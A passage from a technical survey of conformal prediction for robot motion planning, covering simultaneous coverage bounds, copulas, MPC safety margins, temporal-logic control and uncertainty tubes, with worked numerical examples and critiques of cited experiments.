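subject to R(i) = max(α_1 R_1(i), …, α_T R_T(i)), α_t ≥ 0 and α_1 + … + α_T = 1.

Without the last condition, the solver would set all weights to zero. With it, every optimal weight is positive as long as no recorded error is exactly zero. If some weight were zero, the solver could raise it slightly without increasing the quantile, then reduce the quantile by lowering the other weights.

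Standard solvers can't handle this problem directly, because it contains a maximum and a quantile. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the maximum can be replaced by requiring R(i) ≥ α_t R_t(i) for every t, since making R(i) larger than the maximum can never lower the quantile. This removes the need for a binary variable for each run and step to mark where the largest error occurs. The number of such variables would grow with both T and M.

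The quantile is itself the solution of a small linear program, which finds the value q that minimises a sum of penalties. Each score above q adds a penalty of 1 − δ per unit of distance from q, and each score below q adds δ per unit. For δ = 0.05, the penalty per unit is 19 times as large for scores above q, which pushes q up until only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed it. This puts one optimisation problem inside another. Replacing the inner problem with its optimality conditions removes this nesting. Most of these conditions are linear, and each of the rest requires at least one of two non-negative variables to be zero. A problem with such conditions is called a linear complementarity program.

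With 50 runs of 20 steps, the version with binary variables took 0.525 seconds on average and the version without them took 0.207 seconds. The two versions gave practically identical weights.

Minimising C minimises the harmonic mean of the radii r_t = C/α_t, because the weights α_t add up to one and so 1/r_1 + … + 1/r_T = 1/C. Small radii count most in this mean, which favours tight discs at the early steps. An engineer who cares more about the last steps could minimise a different objective, again without losing coverage.

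Runs used for the weights are not available for calibration. Cleaveland and colleagues measured this trade-off when predicting the altitude of a simulated F-16 over 25 steps, with 1,000 runs to divide between the two uses. Using 400 runs for the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly narrower but increased the variance of the coverage by about half.

### How much the union bound gives away

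The survey compares the methods on simulated pedestrians, using a neural network to predict their positions 20 steps (2.5 seconds) ahead. Lindemann and colleagues repeated the experiment 500 times at δ = 0.05, with K = 596 calibration runs, 500 test runs and, for the weighted scores, M = 50 further runs.

| Method | Average coverage | Size of regions | Time to compute the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
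| Union bound | 0.994 | largest | none needed |
| Single score, weights from largest errors | 0.946 | in between | 0.00016 s |
| Single score, optimised weights | 0.946 | smallest | 0.08291 s |

The weighted scores give coverage just below the target of 0.95. Cleaveland and colleagues measured 0.956 with the same K and M and optimised weights. The optimisation takes about 500 times as long as the simple recipe, and the time may grow drastically with T or M. But it runs only once, before deployment, so a delay of this size matters little.

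With K = 596 and δ/T = 0.0025, the union bound has rank ⌈597 × 0.9975⌉ = 596, so it again uses the largest recorded error at every step. A new run exceeds the largest of 596 errors at any one step with probability 1/597, or 0.17 per cent. If no two steps ever failed in the same run, 3.4 per cent of runs would fail at one of the 20 steps. The measured coverage of 0.994 means that only 0.6 per cent of runs failed, so failures at different steps mostly occur in the same few runs.

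The union bound enlarges the regions by an amount that depends on the tail of the error distribution, because it uses the quantile at 1 − δ/T, while the single score uses one close to 1 − δ. For an error with a normal distribution, the 99.75 per cent quantile is about 1.5 times the 95 per cent quantile. If the probability of an error larger than r falls off as 1/r², the ratio is √20, or about 4.5. Cleaveland and colleagues found that the single score improved the regions much more for pedestrians than for the F-16. They suspect this is because the pedestrian errors have longer tails, and the quantiles they plotted support this explanation.

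The union bound is reasonable when there are many runs, the horizon is short and the errors have light tails. It is also reasonable when no runs can be set aside to choose the weights and the training errors are unavailable. Otherwise, the single score is the better default. It has also been used for problems other than predicting pedestrians. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) call the union bound overly conservative and use the weighted score to bound the errors of a learned model of a system's dynamics.

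### Copulas

Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, estimate how errors at different steps depend on each other. They first replace each error R_t by its level U_t, the probability that an error at step t is no larger than this one. A level of 0.9 means that the error is larger than 90 per cent of errors at that step. The copula is the joint distribution function of these levels:

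Cop(u_1, …, u_T) = P(U_1 ≤ u_1, …, U_T ≤ u_T).

Simultaneous coverage requires a level for each step such that the copula at those levels is at least 1 − δ. Each level is then converted back into a distance. If all steps use the same level u, the u required for T = 20 and δ = 0.05 varies with the dependence between steps as follows.

| Relation between the errors | Value of the copula | Level needed at each step |
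|---|---|---|
| No two steps ever fail in the same run | 1 − 20(1 − u) | 0.9975 |
| Independent | u²⁰ | 0.9974 |
| Same level at every step of a run | u | 0.95 |

The top row is the union bound. If errors at different steps were independent, the regions would be barely smaller, so nearly all the possible gain comes from errors that persist from one step to the next. This persistence is also why the steps of one run can't be used as separate data points.

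To estimate the copula, Sun and Yu divide the calibration runs into two halves. The first half gives the distribution of errors at each step. They use it to convert the errors in the second half into levels, and search for the smallest levels u_1, …, u_T that enough of these runs stay within at every step. They compared the result with the union bound at a target of 90 per cent. The sizes are average areas, or average volumes for the drone.

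| Data and number of steps | Coverage, union bound | Size, union bound | Coverage, copula | Size, copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated particles, low noise, 25 | 97.3% | 1.97 | 91.3% | 1.08 |
| Simulated particles, high noise, 25 | 94.5% | 5.80 | 90.6% | 5.27 |
| Simulated drone, 10 | 91.6% | 32.2 | 90.0% | 17.1 |
| Daily COVID-19 cases, 50 | 95.4% | 610 | 90.5% | 409 |
| Cars in traffic, 30 | 98.8% | 397 | 90.2% | 127 |

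The gain is largest for the cars, where the union bound gave regions covering every lane of the road. Both figures in the COVID-19 row have weak guarantees. Only 100 calibration series were available, while a union bound over 50 steps at δ = 0.1 needs 499 to give finite regions under the usual formula. The copula method fell below its target in one of three trials on these data, which Sun and Yu attribute to the small calibration set.

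Small sets also call for caution because coverage can fall below 1 − δ. The paper's theorem states that coverage is at least 1 − δ for any levels that satisfy the condition on the second half, but its proof covers only new runs that exceed the chosen levels at every step, and exceeding even one level breaks the bound. Suppose δ = 0.05, there are five steps with independent errors, the second half contains 19 runs, and the first half is so large that the distribution at each step is practically known. All 19 runs must respect the levels, so the search returns the highest level seen at each step. A new run stays below the level at a given step with probability 19/20, but below all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

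The shortfall arises because the search adjusts five numbers to the same 19 runs meant to certify them. With thousands of runs the shortfall becomes small, which fits the coverage in the table. It disappears if every step uses the same level, because each run then has a single score, its largest U_t, and the ordinary proof applies. Sun and Yu also tried this variant and found no significant difference in performance, so there is little reason to prefer separate levels.

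When every step uses the same level, the copula method closely resembles the weighted maximum. Both put the errors from all steps on one scale and take the largest. But the copula method needs the upper part of the error distribution at every step, while the weighted maximum needs only one number per step. Sun and Yu recommend their copula method only when calibration data are abundant.

### Several agents at once

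A scene with several pedestrians needs a bound for each of them at every step. The union bound would have to divide δ by the number of steps times the number of pedestrians, which for 20 steps, six pedestrians and δ = 0.05 raises the minimum from 399 runs to 2,399. The single score only takes its maximum over more errors:

R = max over t and n of α_{t,n} R_{t,n},

where n numbers the agents. Each agent then gets its own disc of radius C/α_{t,n}, and all the discs hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Separate weights per agent make sense if the numbering has a meaning, for example if agent 1 is always a cyclist and agent 2 a pedestrian. If the tracker numbers people in arbitrary order, they should all share the same weights.

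*CoCoNav* (2026), on robots in crowds, uses the Euclidean norm of all the pedestrians' errors instead of the maximum. If six pedestrians are each half a metre from their predicted positions, the maximum is 0.5 metres but the norm is 0.5 × √6, or about 1.2 metres. A bound on the norm does not specify how the error is divided among the pedestrians, so a planner that must keep a safe distance from each one has to allow for the full bound around each. The same applies to the steps of a run when one norm combines their errors. In Sun and Yu's particle simulation with low noise, this gave an average area of 7.21, against 1.08 for the copula method.

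### Ellipses, densities and several possible futures

A disc allows the same error in every direction, but a pedestrian's path is often easier to predict than their speed along it. Let a be the error along the direction of travel, b the error across it, and s_a and s_b their typical sizes on separate data. The score √((a/s_a)² + (b/s_b)²) gives an ellipse with half-axes C × s_a and C × s_b. If errors along the path are typically four times as large as errors across it, the ellipse has a quarter of the area of a disc as wide as the ellipse is long. Sun and Yu mention the general form of this score, the Mahalanobis distance, which also allows for correlated errors in different directions.

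Ellipses are convenient for planners because they are convex and have few parameters. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) puts ellipsoids around the obstacles a robot perceives and inflates them by a calibrated factor. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses ellipsoidal regions for navigation in crowds.

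A single ellipse is a poor fit for a pedestrian who may turn either left or right at a corner. A predictor trained to minimise its average error may place the pedestrian straight ahead, between the two turns, where the pedestrian will not go. If both turns end three metres from that point, a disc centred there needs a radius of at least three metres to include them. It then covers at least 28 square metres, mostly where the pedestrian will not be. Two discs with half-metre radii, one around each likely position, would cover 1.6 square metres in total.

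One way to get such a region is to estimate a probability density p̂ for the future position and use −p̂, evaluated at the true position, as the score. The region consists of all points where the density is at least −C, and it can have any shape, including several separate parts. A poor density estimate makes the region larger but does not invalidate it. For a whole run, one can again take the largest weighted score over the steps. The survey warns that such regions can be hard to compute, and irregular shapes also make the planner's optimisation problem harder.

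Another method, which takes less computation, uses predictors that sample several possible futures, such as diffusion models. The score at each step is the distance from the true position to the nearest sampled one, and the region is a set of equal discs, one around each sample. For a whole run, one can either require a single sampled future to stay close to the truth throughout or let the nearest sample change from step to step. The second option never gives a larger C, and its guarantee is enough for a planner that has to avoid all the discs at every step.

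The planner must avoid every disc, because the guarantee is only that the true position lies in one of them. Calibration and deployment must also use the same number of samples, since the nearest of 50 samples is usually closer to the true position than the nearest of five.

### Bands that widen for erratic movers

All these regions are fixed in size in advance, whoever the pedestrian is. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia, 2024) gives the example of a street at night where 90 per cent of pedestrians are sober and walk predictably, while 10 per cent are drunk. The regions could again reach their target coverage on average while failing often for the drunk pedestrians. Separate bounds for each group would not help, since a car can't tell in advance who is drunk.

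It can, however, watch how well its predictions have worked so far. Zhou and colleagues start from adaptive conformal inference, an online method that widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it after a success. By itself, this method controls only the long-run share of misses and gives no guarantee for a whole run of fixed length. They add one in three steps, described here for a position in one dimension:

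1. Run the online method on each calibration run, from first step to last, to get a band that changes width along the way.
2. Score the run by the largest distance by which the true position leaves its band at any step, or zero if it never does.
3. Take the p-th smallest score as a margin Q, and widen the band of every new run by Q on both sides at every step.

A new run stays inside its widened band exactly when its score is at most Q, so the standard conformal proof gives coverage at all time steps simultaneously. The online method can use a run's own past because it applies the same rule to every run. If the online band has a half-width of 0.2 metres for a steady walker and 0.8 metres for an erratic one, a Q of 0.3 metres widens these to 0.5 and 1.1 metres.

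The formal guarantee still holds only on average over all pedestrians. In experiments, the bands also covered erratic pedestrians more reliably, but this is not guaranteed. The bands can adapt only after the first large prediction errors, so they offer little extra protection at the start of an encounter. The basic version predicts only one step ahead, although Zhou and colleagues describe an extension to several steps. The speed at which the bands adapt must also be tuned on separate runs.

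### Calibrating a whole distance field

A planner needs only the distance from each point in space to the nearest pedestrian. If two pedestrians end up in each other's predicted positions, both predictions are wrong by metres, but the set of occupied places is exactly as predicted. A pedestrian who ends up further from the robot than predicted also adds to the prediction error without adding danger. Shin, Lee and Yang (2025) therefore proposed an "egocentric" score, which measures how much closer obstacles are to a candidate robot position than predicted.

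That score evaluates each candidate position separately. In *From Prediction Uncertainty to Conformalized Distance Fields for Safe Motion Planning*, Shin, Ra and Yang (2026) calibrate the whole distance field, which gives the distance from every point to the nearest obstacle. They compute a lower bound on the true field that is meant to hold at all points simultaneously. If the bound holds, any path that keeps enough distance according to it is safe, however the planner found it. The planner can therefore compare thousands of candidate paths without correcting for each one separately.

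A field has infinitely many values, so calibrating it directly would be impractical. Shin and colleagues found that the differences between predicted and true fields are combinations of a few recurring patterns that change little over time, so a short list of coefficients can describe each difference. They fit the bound to these coefficients in advance and adjust it during operation. The computing time per step hardly depends on the number of obstacles. They tested the method on recorded pedestrians and on a simulated quadrotor among up to 280 moving obstacles. The method reached goals where planners based on pointwise or egocentric scores became too cautious or too slow.

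## Planning around other moving agents

A planner can use the prediction regions from the previous section by keeping the robot far enough from every position they contain. In their planning paper, Lindemann and colleagues build this rule into MPC and prove that the robot stays safe with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof relies on conditions that are easy to overlook, and the paper's own driving experiment does not meet several of them.

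### The problem

Let x_t be the robot's state at step t and u_t its control input. The engineer has an exact model of the robot's motion, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). Y_t stands for the positions of all the other agents at step t, and their trajectory comes from an unknown distribution. A function c(x, y) expresses the safety requirement and is at least zero when the situation is acceptable. If the robot has to keep half a metre from a pedestrian, then c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ − 0.5, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. The function can also express the opposite wish: c(x, y) = 2 − ‖x − y‖ tells the robot to stay within two metres of someone. The task is to choose inputs that keep a cost J low, such as the energy used, while

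P(c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0 for every t from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's inputs do not change the distribution of the agents' trajectories. They argue that this holds approximately for a car that drives cautiously enough not to affect how pedestrians behave. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) objects that people do adjust to a robot, so a new plan can invalidate fixed bounds.

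### Turning a radius into a safety margin

The planner can't evaluate c at the true future position Y, because it has only the prediction ŷ and the radius C. It therefore needs a condition on ŷ that implies c(x, Y) ≥ 0 for every Y within distance C. Such a condition exists if c is Lipschitz continuous in the agent's position, which means that moving the agent by a distance d changes c by at most L × d for some constant L. If Y lies in its region, then

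c(x, Y) ≥ c(x, ŷ) − L‖Y − ŷ‖ ≥ c(x, ŷ) − LC.

The right-hand side is at least zero if the planner enforces the tightened constraint

c(x, ŷ) ≥ LC.

For the distance requirement, L = 1, because moving a pedestrian by d changes the distance to the robot by at most d. With C = 0.8 metres, the constraint becomes ‖x − ŷ‖ − 0.5 ≥ 0.8, so the robot stays at least 1.3 metres from the predicted position. With several pedestrians, c is the distance to the nearest one minus 0.5. If C bounds the largest error among them, L is still 1, and the robot stays at least 1.3 metres from each predicted position.

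The margin depends on how the engineer writes the requirement. Squaring the distances gives c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖² − 0.25, which is at least zero in the same situations. But if distances can reach 20 metres, L becomes 40 and the tightened constraint is ‖x − ŷ‖² ≥ 0.25 + 40 × 0.8, so the robot would have to keep 5.7 metres away instead of 1.3. The planner can avoid this by computing the smallest value of c over the whole region, which gives the exact margin but places one optimisation problem inside another.

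At each step t, the planner chooses inputs that minimise J subject to the motion model, the limits on inputs and states, and the tightened constraint for the next H steps. Requiring c to be at least some number defines a convex set when c is concave in the robot's state, but the planning paper instead lists convexity of c among its conditions for the problem to be convex. Distance is not concave. For example, the robot may pass a pedestrian on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths goes straight through the pedestrian. A solver may therefore fail to find the plan with the lowest J. Safety is unaffected because the proof covers every plan that satisfies the constraints.

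### Planning once

In the simplest scheme, the planner solves the problem at time 0 for the whole run (H = T), and the robot carries out the plan without observing the agents again. Let E be the event of simultaneous coverage, which has probability at least 1 − δ. If E occurs, the inequality above gives c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0 at every step, so the plan is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

The planner may compare millions of plans and pick the one that scores best on its objective, which usually passes along the edge of a region. Such a search often invalidates a statistical guarantee. Suppose a planner tests 100 plans directly on recorded encounters, replaying 20 encounters for each plan. If each plan would collide in 5 per cent of encounters, on average 36 of them will get through the test without a collision and look safe.

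The conformal bound avoids this problem because E depends only on the pedestrians and the predictor. When E occurs, every plan that satisfies the tightened constraints is safe, so it doesn't matter which one the planner selects or how. The argument relies on the robot not influencing the pedestrians. If they reacted to the robot, each plan would have its own event E, and the planner could pick a plan for which that event is unlikely.

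### Planning again at every step

A plan made once has to allow for large prediction errors at distant steps, and it ignores everything the robot observes on the way. MPC replaces the plan at every step, and its safety proof requires less of the predictor.

Write ŷ_{t+1|t} for the prediction of step t+1 made at step t, and C_{t+1|t} for its radius. At step t, the robot applies only the first input of its plan, which takes it to x_{t+1}. The planner has checked this state against the newest prediction, so

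c(x_{t+1}, ŷ_{t+1|t}) ≥ L C_{t+1|t}.

If the true position at step t+1 lies within C_{t+1|t} of the prediction made at step t, then c(x_{t+1}, Y_{t+1}) ≥ 0. The run is therefore safe if the one-step errors stay within their radii at all T steps. In a run of 20 steps, the predictor makes 210 predictions (20 + 19 + … + 1), but the safety proof uses only the 20 one-step predictions.

The constraints on later steps still matter, because they keep the robot out of situations it can't escape. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second plans only half a second ahead, its plan covers five metres of road, but it needs ten metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared.

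The safety proof does not use the later steps, so the planner may use smaller regions for them. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues suggest giving each later step the one-step radius that will apply when the robot is about to reach it. For the earlier predictor that gets only the walking speed wrong, the radius grows by 0.2 metres per step. At time 0, the radius for step 8 is therefore 1.6 metres, but by step 7 it will have shrunk to 0.2 metres.

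The size of the radius can determine whether the robot moves at all. Suppose the predictor places a pedestrian in the middle of a corridor four metres wide at step 8. With a radius of 1.6 metres and a required distance of half a metre, the robot has to keep 2.1 metres from the predicted position. The walls are only two metres from that position, so no plan can take the robot past the pedestrian at that step. With the one-step radius, the robot needs only 0.7 metres and has room to pass. Roboticists call the first outcome the freezing robot problem, in which the predicted uncertainty blocks every path and the robot stops. Stopping does not guarantee safety, since a pedestrian may walk towards the robot.

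### When the planner finds no solution

The theorem for repeated planning assumes that the optimisation problem has a solution at every step. New predictions can make the problem unsolvable at any step, for example when a pedestrian turns and the new prediction region covers the only way out.

If the problem has no solution in some runs, the proof still shows that the probability that a collision directly follows a step with a valid plan is at most δ. It does not bound the probability of a collision after a step at which the solver failed and the robot had to rely on a fallback such as emergency braking. Suppose δ = 0.05, the solver fails in 20 per cent of runs, and emergency braking ends in a collision in a quarter of those. The overall collision probability could then be 10 per cent without contradicting the theorem.

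The promised 5 per cent limit on collisions may not hold even among runs in which the solver never failed. If only half of all runs are free of solver failures, collisions in 5 per cent of all runs could mean a 10 per cent collision rate in that half. A test report should therefore state how often the planner found no solution and what the robot did then.

Engineers often add slack variables, which let the solver violate a constraint for a large penalty. That constraint can then no longer make the problem infeasible, but whenever the solver uses the slack, the robot is closer to the other agent's predicted position than the minimum distance used in the safety proof.

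Ordinary MPC solves this difficulty by requiring each plan to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. This requirement is hard to meet here because the constraints depend on predictions that haven't been made yet. According to the survey, the general case is an open problem.

### Keeping the earlier regions

Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, solve the problem for tasks with a fixed end. Their planner always plans up to step T, so its horizon shrinks by one at each step. It also keeps all the regions it has computed so far. For a future step τ, the planned state is acceptable if it satisfies the tightened constraint for at least one of the predictions of step τ made up to now:

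max over s from 0 to t of [c(x_τ, ŷ_{τ|s}) − L C_{τ|s}] ≥ 0.

The robot may enter the newest prediction region as long as it stays outside an older one. This is safe if all the regions simultaneously contain the other agent's true position, because any place outside even one region must then be free. Stamouli and colleagues therefore calibrate a single score, the largest weighted error over all pairs of prediction time and predicted time, which for T = 20 covers all 210 predictions.

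If the planner finds a solution at time 0, it will find one at every later step. Each new prediction adds another way to satisfy the constraint and removes none, so the rest of the previous plan stays acceptable, and the robot can always follow it if the solver finds nothing better.

The scheme still needs a solution at time 0, when the regions for distant steps are largest. It also needs an exact model of the robot, because otherwise the robot would not reach the position predicted in the old plan.

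Stamouli and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated robot among three pedestrians, with 610 calibration runs, T = 20 and δ = 0.1. In one run, the robot had to reach a target at step 20. The original method of Lindemann and colleagues classified the target as safe at time 0 but unsafe at step 2, and had no solution from then on. The new method kept using the region it had computed at time 0 and continued to find plans.

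Of 1,000 test runs, 973 stayed within the new regions and 984 stayed within the original method's regions. Stamouli and colleagues take this as a sign that the new regions are tighter. However, 973 is higher than expected, because a single score calibrated at 90 per cent should cover about 900 runs, with a standard deviation of about 15. Either the count includes only some of the 210 regions, or the test runs were easier to predict than the calibration runs.

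### Two simulated experiments

Lindemann and colleagues tested their planner in two simulators, ORCA and CARLA. ORCA generates pedestrians who avoid each other. CARLA is a driving simulator, in which they built a crossing where pedestrians walk between random points at random speeds. In both experiments, they set δ = 0.05 and predicted the pedestrians' positions with a neural network that accounts for how pedestrians influence each other.

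| | ORCA pedestrians | CARLA crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians per run | 3 | 4 |
| Training runs | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Calibration runs | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Test runs | 500 | 100 |
| Length of a run | 20 steps (2.5 seconds) | 60 steps (30 seconds) |
| Planning horizon H | 20 steps | 10 steps |

In the ORCA experiment, the regions computed at time 0 contained the true positions at every step in 498 of the 500 test runs (99.6 per cent), against a guarantee of 95 per cent. The excess comes from the union bound, which here uses the fifth-largest calibration error at each step. Replanning lowered the average cost by 11 per cent, from 414 with a single plan to 367.1, and the robot took a more direct path to its goal. The paper reports no collision count for these runs.

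In the CARLA experiment, planning only once was impossible because the prediction regions for a 30-second plan left no solution. With replanning, the car violated the safety distance in one of 100 test runs. Lindemann and colleagues say this confirms their theorem, but the planner they ran differs from the one in the theorem.

They divided δ by 30 instead of 60 because they had few calibration runs. Each step can then fail with probability up to 0.05/30, so the union bound over 60 steps is 10 per cent, twice the promised figure. They had enough runs to divide by 60, which requires 1,199, because they had 1,500. The bound at each step would then have been the largest calibration error instead of the second-largest.

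They also simplified the radii. The calibrated radius for predictions a given number of steps ahead varied slightly between time steps, and they used the smallest value throughout. The radius was therefore a little smaller than the calibration required at every other time step. Using the largest value would have kept the guarantee.

Finally, they added slack variables because the planner's simple model did not match how the simulated car moved. The slack meant the car could enter the safety margin, and the mismatch meant the planner lacked the exact motion model that the proof requires.

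The test result is still encouraging. If the true violation rate were 10 per cent, the chance of at most one violation in 100 runs would be only about three in 10,000. The one-step predictions also stayed within their radii 99.985 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 99.83 per cent they were calibrated for. But these figures are evidence only about this car and crossing, and they do not show that the theorem applies to the modified planner. In both experiments, the pedestrians' trajectories were generated without the robot, so the assumption that pedestrians don't react to it held by construction.

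### Tasks with order and timing

The constraint c applies at each step separately. A delivery robot may instead have to meet a courier within the next three steps while always keeping clear of pedestrians. STL can express this task, but the planner then has to decide at which step to meet the courier.

*Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tightens each predicate in the formula separately. Tightening the robustness ρ of the whole formula, using a Lipschitz constant for ρ, can be very cautious because it subtracts the largest prediction error of the run even if the formula depends on an early step with a small error.

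For each predicate h(x, y) ≥ 0 and each future step t, they introduce a variable z_t that can be only 0 or 1, and require

min over y in the region of h(x_t, y) ≥ ε − M(1 − z_t),

where M is a very large number and ε a very small positive one. If z_t = 1, the predicate has to hold for every agent position in the region. If z_t = 0, the right-hand side is so negative that the constraint has no effect. Further constraints connect these variables according to the formula. "Always" requires the variables for all steps in the interval to be 1, and "eventually" requires at least one of them to be 1.

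Suppose the robot has to come within two metres of the courier at step 1, 2 or 3, and the radii for these steps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres. To be certain of this, it must come within 1.8, 1.6 or 1.4 metres of the predicted position, depending on the step. The constraint z_1 + z_2 + z_3 ≥ 1 lets the solver pick the most convenient step. The solver can choose after seeing the predictions, because every region contains the courier at its step with a joint probability of at least 1 − δ.

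The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such problems are hard to solve in general, and can quickly become harder as the task gets longer. Yu and colleagues also describe a version that computes a lower bound on ρ, so the planner can require a margin or maximise it. This version gives more robust plans but takes more computation.

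Replanning is also harder than in collision avoidance, because the planner has to account for what happened at earlier steps. Once a robot has avoided a pedestrian at step 2, its planner can ignore that step. But if the plan was to meet the courier at step 2 and the courier unexpectedly turned away, the planner has to make up for the missed meeting at step 3, which may be impossible.

Like Stamouli and colleagues, Yu and colleagues keep the earlier regions. They prove that a task with a solution at time 0 remains solvable and succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Both results hold whenever the other agents stay inside all the regions, so the two failure probabilities do not have to be added together. In the collision-avoidance scheme, by contrast, solvability at later steps is certain.

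The agents in this method need not be moving objects. In one case study, the controller regulates the temperature of a public hall next to two rooms whose temperatures it can't set, and those room temperatures take the place of the pedestrians' positions.

### Choosing the confidence along the way

The planners above fix the failure probability in advance, either for the whole run or for each step. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner choose this probability at each step, so the robot can accept more risk in a narrow gap and less in open space.

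They give every location on a grid a confidence for each time step. The confidence is the share of calibration runs in which the largest prediction error at that step was no larger than the distance from the location to the nearest predicted obstacle. If a location is 1.2 metres from the nearest predicted pedestrian, and the largest error at that step was at most 1.2 metres in 970 of 1,000 calibration runs, its confidence is 97 per cent.

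The planner then searches for a fast path through locations that are safe with enough confidence. To save computation, it uses safe interval path planning, an existing method that merges consecutive safe time steps at a location into one interval. A location that is free from step 3 to step 40 counts as one state in the search instead of 38.

Under the union bound, the steps' failure probabilities add up, so a 20-step path with 99 per cent confidence at each step could fail up to 20 per cent of the time.

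The theorem of Liang and colleagues assumes that each confidence level is correct for the path the planner selected. Conformal prediction guarantees this for levels fixed in advance, but the planner selects its levels after seeing the predictions. Suppose 90 per cent of scenes are quiet, with errors below half a metre, and 10 per cent are crowded, with errors of 1.5 metres. A half-metre margin then has 90 per cent confidence. In quiet scenes, the planner has room for a two-metre margin and uses it. In crowded scenes, only half a metre is available, so the planner accepts 90 per cent confidence and fails every time. For a single step, the claimed failure probability averages 1 per cent over all scenes, but the true probability is 10 per cent.

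Setting a minimum confidence level in advance fixes the argument, because every margin the planner accepts is then at least as large as the margin for that level, which does have a guarantee. In the example, a minimum of 90 per cent correctly bounds the failure rate at 10 per cent. But the sum over the steps must then use the minimum level, so choosing a higher confidence in open space does not reduce the total.

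A smaller correction is to divide by K + 1 instead of K in the confidence formula, because otherwise a location beyond the largest calibration error gets a confidence of 100 per cent. Liang and colleagues illustrate the planner with simulated scenes but do not report collision rates over many runs.

### Limiting the severity of errors

A limit on the failure probability treats all failures alike, so coming one centimetre too close to a pedestrian counts as much as hitting them at full speed. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) replaces the probability with a measure of tail risk, which also depends on how bad the failures are.

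The best-known measure of this kind is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At level 0.9, it is the average of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. Suppose the ten largest of 100 calibration errors are nine of 0.6 metres and one of three metres. The conformal bound for δ = 0.1 is the 91st smallest error, which is 0.6 metres. The average of the ten largest is 0.84 metres. If the worst error were six metres instead of three, the conformal bound would not change, but the average would rise to 1.14 metres. Eom and Ersal's method covers a family of such measures, called spectral risk measures, which take a weighted average of all outcomes and give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones.

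The radius λ is the smallest value for which the tail risk of the loss, defined as the prediction error minus λ, is no larger than a chosen threshold. With CVaR and a threshold of zero, λ is roughly the average of the largest 10 per cent of errors. The calculation also includes one imaginary run with the worst possible loss. This run serves the same purpose as the infinite score in ordinary conformal prediction, but its loss has to be finite, so the engineer must know an upper limit on the loss. The planner then uses λ in a tightened constraint of the same form as before.

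The weights in this calculation depend on the true distribution of the loss. Eom and Ersal estimate it from 100 separate runs, so the guarantee is only as exact as that estimate. In one of their tests, using 1,000 runs gave no meaningful improvement. The guarantee also limits the risk at each time step separately, not over the whole run.

In their main experiment, a simulated vehicle meets an obstacle moving towards it in a straight line. They deliberately shifted every predicted position by half a metre in both directions and compared their planner with one that estimates the risk using 100 samples from the faulty predictor.

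| Result over 1,000 runs | Sampling from the predictor | Calibrated tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that exceeded the risk limit | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Average time to compute a plan | 104.9 ms | 49.9 ms |

The 6 per cent in the first row are runs in which the tail risk for that particular obstacle path was too high, not collisions. A guarantee averaged over all paths permits such runs. The comparison favours the calibrated planner, because only that planner had data revealing the shift. An engineer with the same 1,000 calibration runs could have measured the shift and corrected the predictor. The solver treats the safety constraint as a large penalty in its objective, so it has the same weakness as a planner with slack variables.

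All the planning experiments above took place in simulation, where an engineer can generate thousands of independent runs from one source. Eom and Ersal list tests on real hardware as future work.

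## Planning when the robot's own motion is uncertain

The planners in the previous section rely on an exact model of the robot's motion. Real robots depart from their models when wheels slip or wind pushes a drone off course, and their estimates of their own position can also be wrong. In each case, conformal prediction can bound the distance between the robot's planned and actual positions.

Write x̂_t for the planned position at step t and x_t for the position the robot really reaches. The score of a run is the largest gap,

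R = max over t of ‖x_t − x̂_t‖.

The bound C from K calibration runs gives a tube made up of a disc of radius C around each planned position. A new run that is exchangeable with the calibration runs stays inside the whole tube with probability at least 1 − δ.

The planner must keep the entire tube out of obstacles, so it expands every obstacle by C on all sides, much as it does with other agents. It must also fit the last disc inside the goal region. With C = 0.4 metres, every gap the robot passes through must be at least 0.8 metres wider than the robot, and a circular goal with a radius of one metre shrinks to a radius of 0.6 metres, which leaves 36 per cent of its area.

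### How choosing a plan breaks the tube

The planners in the previous section could search freely because their plans did not affect the pedestrians' prediction errors. But the robot's own errors depend on its controls. For example, a fast turn causes more slip than a slow one. The planner picks its controls after the engineers have computed C, so the plan it executes may be very different from the calibration plans.

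Suppose the model of a delivery robot leaves out wheel slip. On 96 per cent of plans, the robot stays within 0.2 metres of the planned path. The other 4 per cent contain a corner taken too fast, where the robot slides a metre off the path. Engineers calibrate on randomly drawn plans and, with enough runs, get C = 0.2 metres for δ = 0.05.

In deployment, the planner draws n plans for each delivery and executes the one with the shortest predicted travel time. Fast corners have no drawback in the model, so suppose the planner always chooses a plan with a fast corner if it has drawn one. The tube then fails with probability 1 − 0.96ⁿ, the chance that at least one of the n plans contains a fast corner.

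| Plans compared | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that leave the 95 per cent tube | 4% | 18% | 56% | 98% |

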